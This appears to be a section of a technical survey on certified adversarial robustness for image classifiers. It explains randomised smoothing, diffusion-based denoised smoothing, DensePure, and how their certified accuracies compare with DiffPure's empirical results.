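Every robust accuracy score for a diffusion purifier is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Denoised smoothing uses the same Gaussian noise and the same kind of diffusion model, but it gives a lower bound. It adds noise to many copies of an image, denoises them, and classifies each one. If enough of the labels agree, then provably no perturbation below a certain $\ell_2$ length can change the majority label.

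### Randomised smoothing

The proof comes from randomised smoothing, which needs no denoiser. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often to copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

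Suppose $f$ gives the top label with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half. Then $g$ returns the same label for every perturbed image $x + \delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 84% and about 3.1 at 99.9%.

The attacker's perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ without changing its shape. The defender knows that $f$ gives the top label on at least a share $p$ of the original cloud, but not where the errors lie. In the worst case, all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, on the side towards which the cloud moves. After the shift, the top label's share is then

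$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $R$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone, because for any longer perturbation some base classifier has the same vote shares and changes its label.

This argument does not depend on how the attacker found $\delta$, so the quality of the gradients and the number of updates are irrelevant. The theorem also holds for any base classifier, deterministic or random, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. The proof remains valid even if the denoiser is poor, but the classifier then makes more errors on the noisy copies, which lowers $p$ and shrinks the radius, or leaves no majority at all.

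The proof requires the attacker to choose the perturbation before the defender draws the noise, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* The guarantee therefore does not cover fixed-noise attacks.

### From a vote to a certificate

For a neural network, the defender can only estimate $p$. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 new ones to count how often that label appears. They use the count to compute a lower confidence bound on $p$, and this bound is too high at most 0.1% of the time. If the bound exceeds one half, the program returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

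The defender sees only the image that arrives, which may already have been attacked. The theorem covers this case too. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker moved the original by less than that, the smoothed classifier would have given the original the same label.

Computing a certificate took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A faster procedure, which takes a majority vote over 100 copies and returns a label without a radius, took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of photographs. An attacker whose perturbation stays within the certified radius cannot give another label the majority, but can bring the vote so close to even that the procedure abstains.

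### Adding a diffusion model

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a specially trained denoiser in front of it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced that denoiser with a public diffusion model, so neither network needed further training.

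The only adjustment is to the noise. Smoothing adds noise to the image at full strength, but a diffusion model expects an image that has shrunk slightly. Multiplying the noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ puts it in the right form, provided that

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The program finds the step $t$ that satisfies this equation, runs the diffusion model once, and passes the resulting estimate $\hat{x}_0$ to the classifier. The diffusion model works on colour values from −1 to 1, so the radius must be halved for the usual scale from 0 to 1.

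Carlini and colleagues used one denoising step because it was faster and more accurate than the full random process. Each random step adds noise, and the model fills in invented detail that can belong to another class. A deterministic sampler was even more accurate, raising a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0% at $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, but it called the diffusion model 35 times per image.

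Much of the diffusion model's advantage over earlier denoisers comes from training on many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained a model only on noise of 0.5, a classifier reached 60.1% accuracy on its outputs at that level. With a model trained on the standard range of noise levels, accuracy was 72.3%.

### Certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that receive the correct label and a radius of at least the stated size. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. ViT is a vision transformer also trained on a much larger set of photographs. Fine-tuned classifiers were trained further on denoised images.

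| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images, no denoiser (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10, unchanged | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, unchanged | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

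Each entry uses whichever of three noise levels was best for that radius, so a row does not describe a single system. With the unchanged ViT, $\sigma = 0.25$ gives 63.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but 0% at radius 1.0, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 0.95. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 gives 32.1% at radius 1.0, but accuracy without an attack falls from 88.1% to 77.0%.

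On ImageNet, the unchanged classifier reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 33% for the original denoised smoothing. It reached 54.3% at radius 1.0 and 13.1% at 3.0. At the largest radius, it was worse than methods that train a classifier specially for noise, probably because the diffusion model has to generate too much of the picture when the noise is heavy.

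In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the classifier on the most harmful denoising errors, which they found by adjusting the noise with a method like PGD. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 46.6%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet, it rose from 59% to 64% at the same radius, but that test used only 100 images.

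### DiffPure and denoised smoothing side by side

| | DiffPure | Denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies per image | 1 | 100,000 on CIFAR-10, 10,000 on ImageNet |
| Network calls per copy | 100 on CIFAR-10, 150 on ImageNet | 1 |
| Output | always a label | a label with a radius, or an abstention |
| Perturbation limit | any, though most tests use $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
| Time per CIFAR-10 image on an A100 | 5 seconds | about 2 minutes |
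| Chance of error | unknown, since a better attack may exist | at most 0.1% that a certificate is false |
| Role of gradients | determine how strong the test is | none in the certificate |
| Reported accuracy | upper bound | lower bound |

Denoised smoothing makes a thousand times as many network calls as DiffPure on CIFAR-10 but takes only about 23 times as long. The copies are independent, so a graphics processor can handle a thousand at once, whereas DiffPure's steps must run in sequence. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 copies per second. If the 1.5 seconds they report for ImageNet is the time per copy, a certificate there takes more than four hours.

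The two defences can be compared most directly on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, with a WideResNet-28-10. DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 64% and 79%, depending on the attack, and could be lower under a stronger one. Denoised smoothing has a proven accuracy of 55.7% with the unchanged classifier and 63.8% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned system is therefore guaranteed to do about as well as DiffPure did under its most damaging published attack, and its true robustness is probably higher. It is less accurate than DiffPure on clean images, at 85.9% compared with 91.03%.

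### What DiffPure's noise could certify

DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to its input, so the theorem applies to it as well. The random reverse process and the classifier together form the base classifier $f$. At $t^* = 0.1$, the noise corresponds to

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.104}{0.896}} \approx 0.17$$

on the scale from 0 to 1. The best possible result is a unanimous vote. If all $n$ copies get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$, and the radius is

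$$R = 0.17 \times \Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big).$$

The last column of the table divides the radius by $\sqrt{3072}$, which gives the largest $\ell_\infty$ limit that fits entirely inside it on CIFAR-10.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified $\ell_2$ radius | $\ell_\infty$ limit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | none | none |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0005 | practically none |
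| 128 | 0.947 | 0.28 | about 1/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.65 | about 3/255 |

A single purification cannot certify a prediction because one correct label is compatible with almost any value of $p$. At this confidence, a vote needs at least ten copies, all with the same label, to certify anything, and with ten the radius is too small to matter. Kassis and colleagues recommend votes of ten and 128 copies, which may make DiffPure harder to attack but certify very little. Assuming a unanimous vote is also optimistic. If 1% of 100,000 copies get a different label, the radius falls from 0.65 to 0.39.

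None of this covers the usual 8/255 attack, whose $\ell_2$ length can reach 1.74, more than ten times $\sigma$. Certifying that length at DiffPure's noise level would take more than $10^{24}$ noisy copies, all given the same label. With 100,000 copies, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.46 (a $t^*$ of roughly 0.24), and the classifier would have to label every copy correctly despite that much noise.

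The same formula gives a lower bound on how often DiffPure classifies an image correctly after a single purification. If it classifies a particular clean image correctly on 99% of runs, it must still do so on at least 80% of runs after any perturbation of length 0.25, and on at least 27% after one of length 0.5. At length 1.74, which an 8/255 perturbation can reach, the bound is practically zero. DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 therefore depends on what the network does with the noisy image, which only attacks can test.

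### Voting over multi-step denoising

A vote over 100,000 full DiffPure runs would take nearly six hours per CIFAR-10 image at the speed Kassis and colleagues measured for large batches. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes a related idea more practical by shortening the reverse process to ten steps. It runs this process 40 times for each noisy copy and takes a majority vote, which counts as the base classifier's single prediction for that copy. A second vote, over the noisy copies, then gives the certificate in the usual way.

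The inner vote helps because the reverse process is random. Ideally, it samples clean images in proportion to how common they are in nature and how close they are to the noisy image. A single sample can fall in the wrong class, so the most frequent label over 40 samples is more reliable. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, taking more reverse steps raised certified accuracy with the inner vote but lowered it without the vote.

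On ImageNet, DensePure reached a certified accuracy of 77.8% at radius 0.5 and 67.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 74.0% and 59.8% when Xiao and colleagues reran the one-step method. On CIFAR-10, DensePure's 76.6% at radius 0.25 matches the figure Carlini and colleagues published, but it leads by about five points at radii of 0.75 and 1.0. DensePure makes 400 network calls per noisy copy instead of one, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes 40 million calls. Hedayatnia and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier came close to DensePure on ImageNet with one call per copy.

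*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 250 ImageNet photographs under heavier noise, measuring the share that received a correct label and any positive certified radius. At $\sigma = 1.0$, the one-step method scored 62.0% and DensePure with five inner votes scored 61.6%. At $\sigma = 1.5$, DensePure led by 45.6% to 38.4%. Multi-step denoising seems to be worth the extra computation mainly when one step would leave a very blurred picture.

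Shpilevskiy and colleagues also showed how to certify a guided purifier. Their method starts from pure noise and mixes a little of the input into the image at each step, much as MimicDiffusion does. Each mixing step lets in some of the attacker's perturbation, and the noise added afterwards hides part of it. The method tracks how much the steps have revealed about the input in total, using mathematics from data privacy. It stops the guidance when that total reaches what a single noising at level $\sigma$ would reveal, so the usual radius applies. MimicDiffusion has no such limit on its guidance. With five inner votes, the certified method scored 46.8% at $\sigma = 1.5$, about the same as DensePure.

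### Small radii and high costs

Kassis and colleagues exclude certified defences from their evaluation. They argue that the guarantees cover only small $\ell_2$ perturbations, that drawing thousands of samples per input takes too much computation to be practical, and that an attacker can exceed the certified radius with changes people would not notice.

They are right about coverage for the limits that most purification papers use. On a 224×224 photograph, even a radius of 3.0 covers an $\ell_\infty$ limit of only about 2/255, half the usual ImageNet limit. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) agree that certified radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks. They add that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts, which can look harmless even when they are large in $\ell_2$ distance.

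Mangal, Leino and colleagues reply in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that certification ends the cycle of new attacks and new defenses. An empirical score depends on the attacks available at the time of the test, but a proof remains valid when attacks improve. Results since 2019 support this. Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 still holds, and better denoisers and classifiers have since raised the best certified accuracy above 70%. DiffPure's empirical score, by contrast, fell as attacks improved.

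A small proven radius is valuable if something outside the classifier keeps perturbations small. An attacker who controls the whole image, as a seller on a shopping site does, can easily make perturbations larger than the radius, so the operator still has to know how the classifier behaves on those.

Operators can also misread a certificate. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified label is stable but may still be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label 75% of the time would certify every image. Published certified accuracies avoid this problem because researchers know the true labels, but an operator does not. An attacker who exceeds the radius may produce an image whose wrong label is also certified. Cullen and colleagues also advise against showing radii to untrusted users, because an attacker who knows the radius can avoid searching inside it.

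Reducing the computation is easier than enlarging the radius. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes tests that stop drawing noisy copies once there is enough evidence to decide whether an image meets a chosen radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues go further and replace most of the vote with a single pass, using a confidence threshold set on a sample of clean images. In one ImageNet test, at a radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70.06% of images with 2,000 passes each, while their method approved 56.11% with 51 passes each. Their guarantee is weaker. It ensures that, on average, the method approves at most 5% of future inputs despite an attack having changed the label, but it doesn't cover any particular image.

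Another kind of certificate needs no noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output can never change faster than their input, so the margin between the top two scores gives an $\ell_2$ radius in one pass, with no sampling error. It scales these networks to between one and two billion parameters and raises certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to eight points over earlier networks of this type. Because the guarantee comes from the architecture, an operator would have to replace the existing classifier, whereas denoised smoothing can leave it in place.
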